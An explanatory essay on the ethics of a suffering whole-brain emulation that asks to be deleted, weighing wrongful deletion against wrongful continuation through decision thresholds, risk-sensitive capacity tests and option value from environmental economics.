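# Weighing wrongful deletion against wrongful continuation when an emulation asks to be deleted

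## The request and the ways of getting it wrong

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being, but philosophers and neuroscientists have asked for more than a decade how people ought to treat such a model, because something that behaves like a person might also have feelings like a person's. One of the harder cases is an emulation that reports suffering and asks its operators to delete it. Agreeing may end someone who would have recovered and been glad to go on, while refusing may keep someone in agony, possibly for a very long time. The operators have to decide without being certain that the emulation feels anything, or that it is the same person as the donor, the human whose brain they scanned.

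Deletion here means stopping the emulation and erasing every stored state from which anyone could run it again. Switching the computer off but keeping the file is closer to anaesthesia with no fixed end.

### From a scan to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulations, which match a brain's outputs, from emulations, which match them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. A plea for deletion from the diary model would therefore be a guess at what the writer might say, while one from a good emulation would come from the processes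 that would have led the donor to say it.

Ideally, researchers begin an emulation while the donor is alive by recording the activity of the brain's cells, because a map of the wiring does not show how the cells respond. After the donor dies, they preserve the brain tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a full diagram of which neuron connects to which. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body so that it can see, hear and answer.

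Where the recordings are missing, the modellers have to infer the numbers from the wiring diagram. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) lists what a connectome lacks: how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, and how a dose of a chemical such as octopamine affects insect nerve cells. In a Berkeley group's 2024 fruit-fly model, every neuron has the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

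A human emulation is a distant prospect. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, reports that nobody has recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution, and a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed the first full fruit-fly brain emulation in a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he thinks a human brain could plausibly run on a computer within the next few decades.

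The first emulations would probably be impaired. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher and former computational neuroscientist, warned in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. Tracing software that misses synapses, the contacts between neurons, could erase memories, causing retrograde amnesia. A simulation that advances in time steps that are too large can make neurons fire in artificial unison. Low-fidelity models might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. The paper assumes that emulation is feasible, so most of this is informed conjecture. The concern about missed synapses has better support, because proofreaders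 found signs of such omissions in the reconstructed brain of a fruit-fly larva.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most current models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that helps to set mood and sensitivity to pain in a living brain. An emulation might therefore speak fluently even though something is badly wrong in the part that produces its distress.

### The example and the two errors

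Suppose a laboratory runs an emulation of a donor who has died. The scan destroyed the brain, so no original remains to consult. The emulation follows a conversation and gives coherent answers, but its memory is damaged and lacks long stretches of the donor's life. It reports severe distress and has asked the laboratory several times to delete it, describing the distress in much the same way each time. The engineers do not know what causes the distress, and they may find out next year or never.

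Saying that the laboratory *should* grant the request means that someone who knew all the relevant facts would grant it. Those facts include whether the emulation feels anything, how long the distress will last, whether repair is possible, and what the emulation would want if its mind were sound and its beliefs true. The laboratory knows few of them, so either granting or refusing the request could be a mistake.

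| | The request should be granted | The request should not be granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | Right: the suffering ends | Wrongful deletion, at cost *D* |
| **Continue** | Wrongful continuation, at cost *S* | Right: a life worth living goes on |

*D* and *S* each measure how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in the same column. *D* therefore depends on what this emulation would lose by being deleted, not on how bad death is in general. If it would have recovered and had forty good years, *D* includes the loss of those years. If it had only a few tolerable months ahead, *D* is far smaller. *S* covers the suffering that deletion would have prevented and whatever wrong there is in overriding a considered wish. How sure the laboratory must be before it deletes the emulation depends on the ratio of *D* to *S*.

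*S* grows for as long as the laboratory goes on refusing, and the clock on the wall may understate the growth. Linssen and Koene observe that with enough computing power operators could run an emulation almost as fast or as slow as they liked. What counts is subjective time, time as the emulation would experience it. At ten times the ordinary speed, a committee that deliberates for a month imposes ten months of distress. (Pausing the emulation and keeping the file would stop that clock, an option that matters mainly to the argument from irreversibility.)

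The errors also differ in how easily they can be discovered afterwards. A laboratory that wrongly keeps an emulation running may learn of its mistake because the emulation can go on complaining, but one that wrongly deletes an emulation will probably never know, because deletion destroys the evidence of whether it would have recovered.

### Why a sincere request can mislead

A coherent and repeated request is evidence that the laboratory should grant it, but weaker evidence than the same request from a healthy person would be.

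The fault that causes an emulation's distress may also cause its wish for deletion. Severe depression can similarly convince people that nothing will help, even when treatment would. Psychiatrists know from many earlier patients how depression usually progresses, but nobody has such a record for faults in emulations. Asking the emulation again later does not help much, because a wrongly set parameter in the model stays wrong until someone changes it and could produce the same request each time.

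The laboratory can look for damage by comparing the emulation with what it knows of the donor. Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests covering memory, language, planning, social understanding and much else, with the donor's own profile as the target. If the donor had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Likewise, if the donor lived with depression for decades, low mood in the emulation may be a sign of faithful copying. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. In the example, the tests would confirm the memory loss and the intact speech but could easily fail to show what causes the distress.

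The wish to be deleted may also pass with time. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift when someone leaves a biological body behind, enough to confound later comparisons with the donor. A plea in the first weeks might express the shock of that change. A wish that persists for a subjective year is less likely to be shock than one that is a week old, so repetition is some evidence here. But if the suffering is real, the emulation suffers for that year while the laboratory waits.

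The emulation may also be mistaken about its prospects. It may think that no repair is possible, or that nobody is working on one, and gaps in its memory could make it a poor judge of both. It also depends on the laboratory for nearly everything it knows about its condition. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that worries about the vulnerability of emulations concern institutional design more than individual ethics. That would favour having someone outside the laboratory explain the prospects to the emulation before anyone relies on its request. A false belief is the easiest of these defects to correct, at least when the truth is known. Often the truth won't be known, and then the emulation's pessimism may be as reasonable as the engineers' hope.

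### What writers on emulation ethics have said

Most of this discussion starts from the principle of analogy that Sandberg (2014) proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* for judging how people treat virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the principle, which holds that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel.

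Sandberg extends the reasoning to human emulations that fall ill. He infers that if it is unethical to "pull the plug" on a biological human, it is also unethical to do so to an emulation in the same condition. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he acknowledges that the world might then end up with many emulation "patients" that take up significant resources, contribute nothing to improving the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

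If people should treat the emulation as they would treat its biological counterpart, then where they may let a human patient die at the patient's own request, they may do the same for the emulation. This principle applies the rules for humans to emulations, and those rules differ between countries and between kinds of act. So the principle does not by itself establish a default against deletion.

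Deleting an emulation is also only loosely comparable to pulling the plug on a patient. When a doctor switches off a ventilator, the patient dies of the underlying illness, but switching off a computer leaves the emulation's file intact, and the operator has to take a further, deliberate step to erase it. Deletion may therefore be more like a lethal injection than like withdrawing treatment, and many people who accept withdrawing treatment reject lethal injection.

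Sandberg does not treat continued existence as safe, either. In the Live Science interview he says a suffering emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and Gizmodo quotes him on emulations that might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes. He asks when we should pull the plug and whether we would store them indefinitely, and leaves both questions open. His general advice for such uncertainty, in his blog post *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, is to get more information if possible, hedge, and try to avoid actions we might regret. This is sensible but only partly helps the laboratory, which might regret either answer.

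Linssen and Koene briefly consider the request. If emulations had the moral status of other people, a suffering one could ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they call "akin to euthanasia". They expect operators to hold different moral views and regulations to allow some options and restrict others. Whether an emulation gets its wish could then depend on whose computers it runs on. They also want clear liability for defects that arise during the scan or from running a model for a long time at too low a fidelity. The laboratory in the example would then have a stake in the answer, because it may have caused the distress it has to judge.

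*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the most explicit treatment of the two harms as separate wrongs. It imagines a company that builds an emulation called Emma and trains her to be useful and safe, creating and deleting many copies in the process. Unlike the emulation in the laboratory, Emma starts as a composite of thousands of scanned brains, so she has no single donor, and the company deletes her copies for its own purposes, not at their request. Early in her development, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she plausibly has emotions before she can do useful mental work. An emulation at that stage might suffer but be unable to make any request worth weighing. Silence at later stages would also prove little, because the company's incentive is to prevent the *appearance* of suffering.

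Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company is liable to wrong Emma, and they treat wrongful destruction and wrongful infliction of suffering as separate wrongs. Avoiding one does not excuse the other. They grant that the company's most promising defence to the charge of destruction is that its other harms have made continued existence worse for emulations like Emma than being destroyed. They add that the company cannot use this defence to clear itself generally, since it relies on the other harms having happened. Similarly, a laboratory whose faulty scan caused an emulation's distress may be to blame for that distress, but deletion may still be better for the emulation now.

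The same paper gives a reason to expect both errors to be larger for an emulation than for a human patient. Bradley and Saad note that if death is bad because of the good life it takes away, an emulation that is not otherwise mistreated could lose far more than a human does, since it might have lived indefinitely. But they also describe harms that last through many millennia of processing and far exceed those of an ordinary human life. Long duration raises *D* if the life ahead is good and *S* if it is bad, so the laboratory cannot show that one error is worse just by pointing out how long an emulation could last.

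## How the costs of error set the confidence needed

The laboratory could be wrong to delete the emulation or wrong to keep it running, so it has to decide how confident it must be before deleting it. The calculation is simplest if the laboratory must make a final decision without waiting for better evidence.

### The threshold for one final decision

Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that granting the request is right. If the laboratory deletes the emulation, it errs with probability 1 − *q* at a cost of *D*, so deleting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. If it keeps the emulation running, it errs with probability *q* at a cost of *S*, so continuing has an expected cost of *qS*. Deletion is the better choice when

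*qS* > (1 − *q*)*D*.

Adding *qD* to both sides gives *q*(*D* + *S*) > *D*, and therefore

*q* > *D*/(*D* + *S*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975, for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing if the patient has the disease. In their version, the harm of treating a healthy patient replaces *D*, and the benefit that an untreated sick patient misses replaces *S*. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first. There are then two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease falls between them.

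| *D* | *S* | Threshold | Expected cost of deleting at *q* = 0.5 | Expected cost of continuing at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 50 | 100 |

Only the ratio of *D* to *S* matters. If wrongful deletion is nine times as bad as wrongful continuation, the laboratory must be 90% sure before it deletes. If the two are equally bad, it should do whatever is more likely to be right. In the last row, wrongful continuation is twice as bad, and a laboratory that thinks the chances are even should delete. Insisting on 99% confidence implies that wrongful deletion is 99 times as bad as wrongful continuation.

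Some people will reject this weighing because they think deletion is never better than continuation, however bad the emulation's life. For them *S* is zero or negative, and no amount of evidence can justify deletion. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, describes a legal parallel in which jurors who find the penalty too severe even for the guilty should acquit whatever the evidence shows.

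For everyone else, *S* depends on the intensity of the suffering and its length in subjective time. Suppose that *D* is 90 and that each subjective month of mild distress adds 1 unit to *S*. If the distress would last ten months, *S* is 10 and the threshold is 90%. If it would be three times as intense and last five years, *S* is 180 and the threshold falls to 33%. Running the emulation at ten times the ordinary speed would turn the ten months of mild distress into a hundred, and the threshold would be 47% if *D* stayed at 90. Speed can also lengthen a good future, and if it multiplies *D* and *S* equally, the threshold doesn't change. A laboratory that applied one fixed ratio to every request would therefore be too strict with some emulations and too lenient with others.

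The costs might also depend on *q*. Deleting an emulation by mistake may seem worse if the evidence for deletion was thin. Laurence Tribe, a legal scholar, argued that this could produce more than one threshold in criminal trials. DeKay shows that it cannot if the costs change linearly with the probability. If both costs change at the same rate, the original formula still holds, with *D* and *S* standing for each error's highest cost.

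### Why "ten guilty" is not a threshold

DeKay explains that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends not only on how certain jurors must be to convict, but also on how well they can tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Many readers have concluded that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% certain, because 10/(10 + 1) is about 0.91, but that threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

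The same would happen with requests for deletion. Two review panels might each receive 1,000 requests and grant any with *q* above 91%. Both are well calibrated, so when they rate a group of requests at 95%, granting is right for 95% of that group. The first panel has poor evidence, and rates 200 requests at 95% and the other 800 at 50%. It grants the 200, 10 of them wrongly, and refuses the 800, 400 of them wrongly. That makes 40 wrongful continuations for every wrongful deletion. The second panel has better evidence, and rates 800 requests at 95% and 200 at 5%. It makes 40 wrongful deletions and 10 wrongful continuations, or four wrongful deletions for every wrongful continuation.

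Suppose this troubles the second panel, and it decides to aim for ten wrongful continuations per wrongful deletion. It would have to refuse about 270 of the requests that it is 95% sure it should grant. That would prevent about 13 wrongful deletions and cause about 256 wrongful continuations, or 19 for each deletion prevented. A panel with a threshold of 91% has already judged that one wrongful deletion is only as bad as ten wrongful continuations, so the change would make things worse by its own standard. DeKay therefore objects to aiming for a particular error ratio, but not to using thresholds.

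*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) also rejects Blackstone's ratio for setting the standard of proof. It proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming a victim of someone wrongly acquitted. This suits emulations better, because each one that asks for deletion runs both risks itself. Blackstone's ratio protects defendants partly by putting other people at risk, whereas an emulation in agony would itself suffer from a panel's caution. An emulation going before the first panel has a 1% chance of wrongful deletion and a 40% chance of wrongful continuation. With the second panel, the chances are 4% and 1%.

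### Stricter tests of capacity for graver choices

Clinical ethicists use a similar idea when they ask whether patients can decide for themselves. A patient has decision-making capacity if she can understand the options, weigh them by her own values and choose. Doctors presume that adults have this capacity. A patient who has it may refuse even life-saving treatment, as some Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions. If she lacks capacity, other people generally decide for her with her welfare in view.

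The ethicist James Drane proposed in 1984 that doctors should apply a stricter test of capacity as the stakes rise, and Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the view in a 1989 book. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) summarises the argument. An assessor can err by authorising a harmful decision by someone who lacks capacity or by overruling someone who has it, and the first mistake becomes worse relative to the second as the risk to the patient grows. In *Re T*, an English case about refusing treatment, the court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

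Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 support requiring greater mental ability for riskier choices, 12 support requiring only stronger evidence of ability, and 7 support neither. The reviewers note that supporters rely mostly on intuition and practical convenience and seldom explain in detail how to balance the errors.

The threshold formula can supply that detail. Suppose the laboratory is 80% sure that the emulation's mind is sound enough for it to choose. If acting on an unsound request for deletion would be nine times as bad as overriding a sound one, the laboratory needs to be 90% sure, so it should not let the request settle the matter. If the emulation asks to go on living, and the two mistakes would be equally bad, 50% is enough, so its wish stands. Alec Buchanan (a different Buchanan) reasons similarly in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment*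 (2004), suggesting that people want more room for error when the consequences are serious.

The most common objection is that the result is incoherent. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, illustrates it with Joe, who needs a safe, simple operation that may save his life. Under the stricter test, Joe could have the capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it. Yet he needs the same information for either answer, since nobody can sensibly accept an operation without understanding what happens if they refuse. Mark Wicclair made this objection in 1991, and Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, restate their own criticism of the stricter test.

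Rob Lawlor replies that Joe's abilities stay the same while the level of ability required changes. He borrows an example from Ian Wilks, in which an acrobat of middling skill is competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. Pugh answers that being able to walk a tightrope includes staying safe, but being able to make one's own choices doesn't include choosing safely. That seems right about the acrobat, but it doesn't settle how sure an assessor must be that someone has the ability.

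Den Hartogh (2015) argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that the stricter test can also be kept without the asymmetry. People who have authority over a choice have it whichever way they choose, so a patient who is not competent to refuse is not competent to accept either. But if one option is very dangerous, doctors may require more ability of anyone facing that choice, including a patient who favours the safe option. Doctors seldom notice this implication because they rarely assess the competence of patients who agree with them.

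Pugh keeps a version of the asymmetry by applying it to the evidence of capacity. Joe either has the capacity to make this choice or lacks it, but his doctor may want better evidence of it before acting on a refusal than before acting on consent. Berens and Kim found no critic who objected to this version. They also found writers who doubt that it differs in practice from requiring more capacity for refusal than for consent, so the lack of objections is only weak support.

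### Competent to ask to live but not to be deleted

On den Hartogh's view, assessors cannot conclude that the emulation is competent to ask to live but not to ask for deletion. If it lacks authority over this choice, its wish to live does not authorise the laboratory to continue, and someone else must decide for it whatever it asks. This matters most if its wishes change from week to week, because a laboratory that treated every plea for deletion as a symptom and every request to go on as valid consent would always get the answer it preferred.

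On Pugh's view, the verdict describes how much the assessors know. They have enough evidence to act on one request but not on the other, and they owe the emulation better tests. Such tests may not exist, since tests that confirm memory loss can still fail to show what causes the distress. In that case the assessors should report that they are unsure whether the emulation is competent, because they don't know enough to call it incompetent.

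When *S* is larger than *D*, a request to continue is more dangerous than a request to be deleted and needs stronger evidence, so the stricter test does not always favour life. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, which draws on interviews about clinical cases, similarly observes that ignoring a refusal of treatment may have graver consequences than respecting it.

Assessors might go further and treat the harmfulness of the request as a sign of incompetence. *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence* (Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young, 2022) defends this for some patients. C was a 50-year-old woman who needed dialysis after a paracetamol overdose damaged her kidneys. Her doctors assured her that the dialysis would be temporary, and she once agreed to it after an hour's talk with her father and a friend, but then refused again. The hospital's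 psychiatrists called her thinking rigid, black-and-white and catastrophic. But in 2015 an English judge found her competent, partly because her records showed that the prognosis had not been consistently hopeful. She died about two weeks after the hearing.

Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young point out that the climate activist Greta Thunberg also describes her thinking as black and white, and nobody calls her incompetent. They infer that C's style of thinking alone could not make her incompetent, and that the harm it led her to choose must also count. Even if they are right about C, their argument starts from a judgment that the choice is seriously harmful. For the emulation, nobody knows whether deletion would be harmful, and *q* measures that doubt. If a laboratory lowered *q* because deletion might be a great loss, and then compared *q* with a threshold that already includes *D*, it would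 be counting the same loss twice.

Wicclair also warned that if assessors can call a choice incompetent whenever they think it harmful enough, a promise to respect competent choices is empty. The laboratory has its own reasons to prefer one answer, including possible liability for a faulty scan, so it would do better to set the standard for competence before it hears the request.

Even a fair finding that an emulation is incompetent would not settle what to do. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) argues that incompetence does not by itself justify overruling a refusal of treatment. An emulation too confused to make a valid request may still be in agony that nobody can relieve, and *q* could then be high whatever it asks for.

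### What the formula cannot settle

The values of *D*, *S* and *q* have to come from outside the formula. *D* and *S* depend on moral arguments about death and suffering. Nobody has ever followed up a request from an emulation, so the laboratory has no record from which to estimate *q*, the chance that such a request is right. Rough ranges are sometimes enough. If everyone agrees that wrongful deletion is between one and nine times as bad as wrongful continuation, the threshold lies between 50% and 90%. A *q* of 95% then favours deletion and a *q* of 40% favours continuing, whichever ratio is correct. If *q* is between 50% and 90%, the decision depends on the ratio.

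The formula also treats the emulation's refusal to go on only as evidence that raises *q*. Pugh draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to explain why that may be inadequate. Dworkin imagined a man who smokes although he knows it is bad for him. People who think they should respect his choice cannot be treating it as evidence of what is good for him, since he agrees that smoking is not. In Dworkin's view, such choices deserve respect because making them lets people live by their own values.

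The laboratory could include in *S* the wrong of overriding a considered wish, but a large enough *D* would still outweigh it. Pugh holds that respecting an autonomous choice takes priority over serving the chooser's interests. If that priority extends to emulations, an emulation known to be of sound mind could refuse to continue however many good years it would lose, just as a patient with capacity can refuse dialysis. The laboratory would then need the formula only because it cannot be sure that the emulation is of sound mind.

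## What irreversibility adds to the case for waiting

The threshold formula assumes that the laboratory decides only once. In practice, the laboratory can refuse the request today and grant it next month, but it cannot reverse a deletion. If the engineers may learn something in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value that economists have a way to quantify.

### Option value, from forests to lives

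The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work by the economist Claude Henry published the same year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), by the legal scholar Sunstein, describes Arrow and Fisher's example. A government must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and it does not yet know what each use will be worth. It can keep the forest this year and still allow logging later, but if it allows logging now, it can't go back to keeping the forest in later years. Arrow and Fisher concluded that analysts should reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for the options it destroys.

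Most analysts had simply replaced the unknown future benefits with their averages, a habit to which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, confesses. Someone who has to choose now can do no better than take the option with the best average. Someone who can wait for the news may take whichever option turns out best. The gap between the two is the option value:

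option value = E[max(*C*, *X*)] − max(E[*C*], E[*X*])

For the laboratory, *C* is the value of continuing, *X* is the value of deleting, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The gap is never negative, because someone who gets new information can always ignore it. Fisher adds that this does not require risk aversion, so a risk-neutral laboratory has the same reason to wait as a risk-averse one.

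Burri (2021), in *The option value of life*, applies the method to suicide and euthanasia. She imagines a patient with a progressive illness that will probably be very painful but has a 10% chance of staying mild. A life that ends today is worth 500 points, one that continues in pain is worth 400, and one that continues with mild symptoms is worth 600. Committing now to live on whatever happens is worth 420 points on average, 80 fewer than dying today. But suppose the patient will soon find out which course the illness takes, and could then choose to die. Staying alive for now has a 10% chance of gaining 100 points and otherwise loses only whatever harm the wait does, so it is worth up to 10 points more than dying today. The patient has good reason to stay alive despite a 90% chance of a bad future.

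### One review period

The same reasoning changes the answer for the emulation. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 points, a lifetime of suffering is worth −200, and the two are equally likely (*q* = 0.5). After one review period, the engineers will know for certain whether the emulation will recover. The distress during that period subtracts *s* = 5 points whatever they find. Deleting the emulation immediately counts as zero.

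| | It will recover | It will not recover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete now** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Continue for good** | 95 | −205 | −55 |
| **Wait, then delete if there is no recovery** | 95 | −5 | 45 |

If the laboratory could only delete now or continue for good, it should delete, but waiting is clearly best when it can review the case and delete later. The option value is 50 points, and distress during the review period reduces this by 5.

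Waiting beats deleting now whenever (1 − *q*)*D* is greater than *s*, which means whenever

*q* < 1 − *s*/*D*.

With these figures, the laboratory should wait until it is more than 95% sure that deletion is right. For a one-off choice with the same stakes, the threshold was 33%. A laboratory that is 80% sure should therefore delete if this is its only chance to decide, and wait if it will have another.

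The case for waiting depends on how good the good news might be and how likely it is, but not on how bad a lifetime of suffering would be. If that suffering subtracted 2,000 points, continuing for good would score −955, but waiting would still score 45, because the laboratory would end the suffering after one period. Burri calls this the "good news principle", adapting a result about business investment that Ben Bernanke proved in 1983. The prospect of endless agony is therefore no argument for immediate deletion, provided that the laboratory really will stop.

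### What the argument for waiting takes for granted

That proviso is one of three conditions. The engineers must expect to learn something that could change the decision, deletion must still be available afterward, and the wait must be bearable.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Delay also gains little if the review is often wrong. In the example, suppose that the review is equally reliable whether or not the emulation can recover. If it is right 70% of the time, waiting is as good as deleting immediately. Below 67%, the laboratory ought to delete even after a hopeful verdict, so the review cannot change the decision. An accuracy of 70% may be a lot to expect from the first reviews of the first emulations, when the tests may not even show what is causing the distress.

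The option value can also be small compared with the other things at stake. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter says there are too few other studies to tell whether this is typical. Similarly, a laboratory might gain more from better estimating how bad the emulation's distress is than from refining an argument about irreversibility.

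The case for waiting depends partly on whether deletion will stay available. Burri describes a family deciding whether doctors should keep a comatose relative alive, when any life the relative wakes to will probably not be worth living. If euthanasia would be available on waking, keeping the patient alive is probably in the patient's interest, because someone could end the patient's life if it turned out badly. Without that option, the patient may be better off if treatment never starts.

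The figures for the emulation show the same thing. Suppose the laboratory might be unable to delete by the end of the review, perhaps because the law has changed or a new owner refuses. If the chance of this is 45%, waiting is no better than deleting now. If a lifetime of suffering counts as a loss of 2,000 points, a 4.5% chance is enough to make waiting no better. The size of the bad outcome therefore matters again once the laboratory can't be sure of being able to delete later.

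Option value supports refusing deletion for now because the choice to delete remains available later. A permanent ban on deletion would remove that choice, and so weaken an argument that people might use to support the ban. A laboratory that saw the ban coming would also have a reason to delete the emulation while it still could. Even without a law, the later choice would in practice be lost if the laboratory found a new reason to postpone at every review.

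A softer rule might discourage deletion without forbidding it. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck suggested that taboos against suicide do something like this. In their view, people in despair project a bleak present into the future and overlook what they might still learn, and the taboo compensates for that. Burri disagrees, because a taboo deters people whose decision to die is reasonable as much as those whose decision is not, and so needlessly prolongs some suffering. Similarly, a flat penalty would discourage deleting an emulation in agony with no prospect of repair as much as deleting one that engineers expect to cure in a week. It would be better to base the rule on what waiting is expected to reveal and how bad the wait would be.

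### When recovery may never come

In the first example, the truth becomes known at a set time. Research rarely works like that, and a failed repair usually leaves engineers slightly less hopeful without teaching them anything else.

Suppose there is an even chance that recovery is possible. If it is possible, it arrives with probability 0.2 in each period. The engineers can't tell whether it is possible except by waiting. Recovery is still worth 100 points whenever it comes.

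Let *p* be the probability that recovery is possible, given that it hasn't happened yet. One more period of waiting brings recovery with probability 0.2*p*, so it is worth 20*p* points on average, and it costs *s*. Each period without recovery is evidence that recovery is impossible, and by Bayes' rule, after *n* such periods,

*p* = 0.8ⁿ/(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

| Periods without recovery | Chance that recovery is possible | Expected gain from one more period |
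|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9 |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9 |

If *s* is 5, waiting is worthwhile only until five periods have passed without recovery. The expected gain only falls after that, so there is no reason to keep waiting for a better period.

If *s* is 12, waiting is never worthwhile, since even the first period brings an expected gain of only 10. The laboratory thinks it as likely as not that the emulation could recover, but the chance that it couldn't, and that the wait would be for nothing, is enough to rule out waiting. If the engineers *knew* that recovery was possible, they should wait, because recovery would take five periods on average and bring a gain of 100 against 60 points of distress.

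The threshold has fallen as well. When *s* is 5, the laboratory should now delete once it is 75% sure that recovery is impossible, compared with 95% when a single review decided the case. It will make mistakes even if it follows this rule perfectly. Out of 100 such emulations, about 34 would recover within five periods and the laboratory would delete the other 66, about 16 of which could have recovered eventually. Waiting longer would save some of those 16, but the added distress for the 50 or so that can't recover would outweigh the benefit of those rescues.

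All of this depends on the figure of 0.2, and here the comparison with medicine fails. Burri's patient can look up how the illness went for earlier patients, but the laboratory would have to guess the rate, and hopeful engineers could justify almost any delay by guessing high. They can at least write down their guess before the first period begins, so that the calculation gives a stopping date they can't quietly move each time a repair fails.

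### Running faster than the news

The harm of waiting, *s*, depends on the emulation's subjective time, so running it at ten times the ordinary speed raises *s* from 5 to 50. Engineers still work in clock time, and if the news comes no faster, the case for waiting becomes much weaker.

In the example with one review, waiting now scores exactly zero, the same as deleting at once, and the threshold drops from 95% to 50%. In the example with uncertain recovery, waiting is hopeless. Even if the engineers knew that recovery was possible, the five periods that it takes on average would cost 250 points of distress for a gain of 100. (These figures keep the good future at 100 points, on the assumption that a recovered emulation would not live ten times longer because it once ran fast.)

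The obvious response is to slow the emulation down. At a tenth of ordinary speed, *s* is 0.5, the threshold with one review is 99.5%, and waiting is worthwhile for 17 periods when recovery is uncertain. But this works only if the engineers can learn while the emulation does very little, for instance by studying its file or fixing the scanning software. If they need to see how it responds to a subjective year of treatment, that year takes ten calendar years, and the emulation suffers as much as before for each thing they learn. A laboratory that refuses a request for deletion therefore has little excuse for running a suffering emulation faster than its engineers can learn from it.

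### Suffering cannot be undone either

So far only deletion has counted as irreversible. Sunstein points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. A month of agony can't be undone either. Engineers may be able to repair an emulation afterwards, and perhaps even remove its memory of the month, but it will still have suffered.

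Since this would make every choice irreversible, people who object to deletion because it is final need to mean something narrower. Sunstein distinguishes several possible meanings. One is that the harm is serious, partly because nobody can repair it. That is surely true of wrongful deletion, but it is already the reason *D* is large. A laboratory that has included the whole lost future in *D* cannot add a further penalty because the loss is permanent. Nor does permanence make a harm serious by itself. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, yet people take no special precautions against it.

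In another sense, used by economists, an irreversible act removes a later choice. This does add something to *D*, and the worked examples measure how much. In Sunstein's remaining sense, a loss is irreversible when the thing lost is unique and no amount of other goods is equivalent to it. People feel this way about an extinct species, and many would say the same of a person. Sunstein concedes, though, that this conception does not suggest any particular approach. It may be a good reason to distrust the points in the tables, but it gives the laboratory no way to decide how much agony would be too much.

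Economists have studied decisions where acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a government that can pay $2 billion now to stop a pollutant, or wait ten years to see how much harm it does. The government can't get the money back once it is spent, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution that builds up during the delay is also partly irreversible, which favours acting now.

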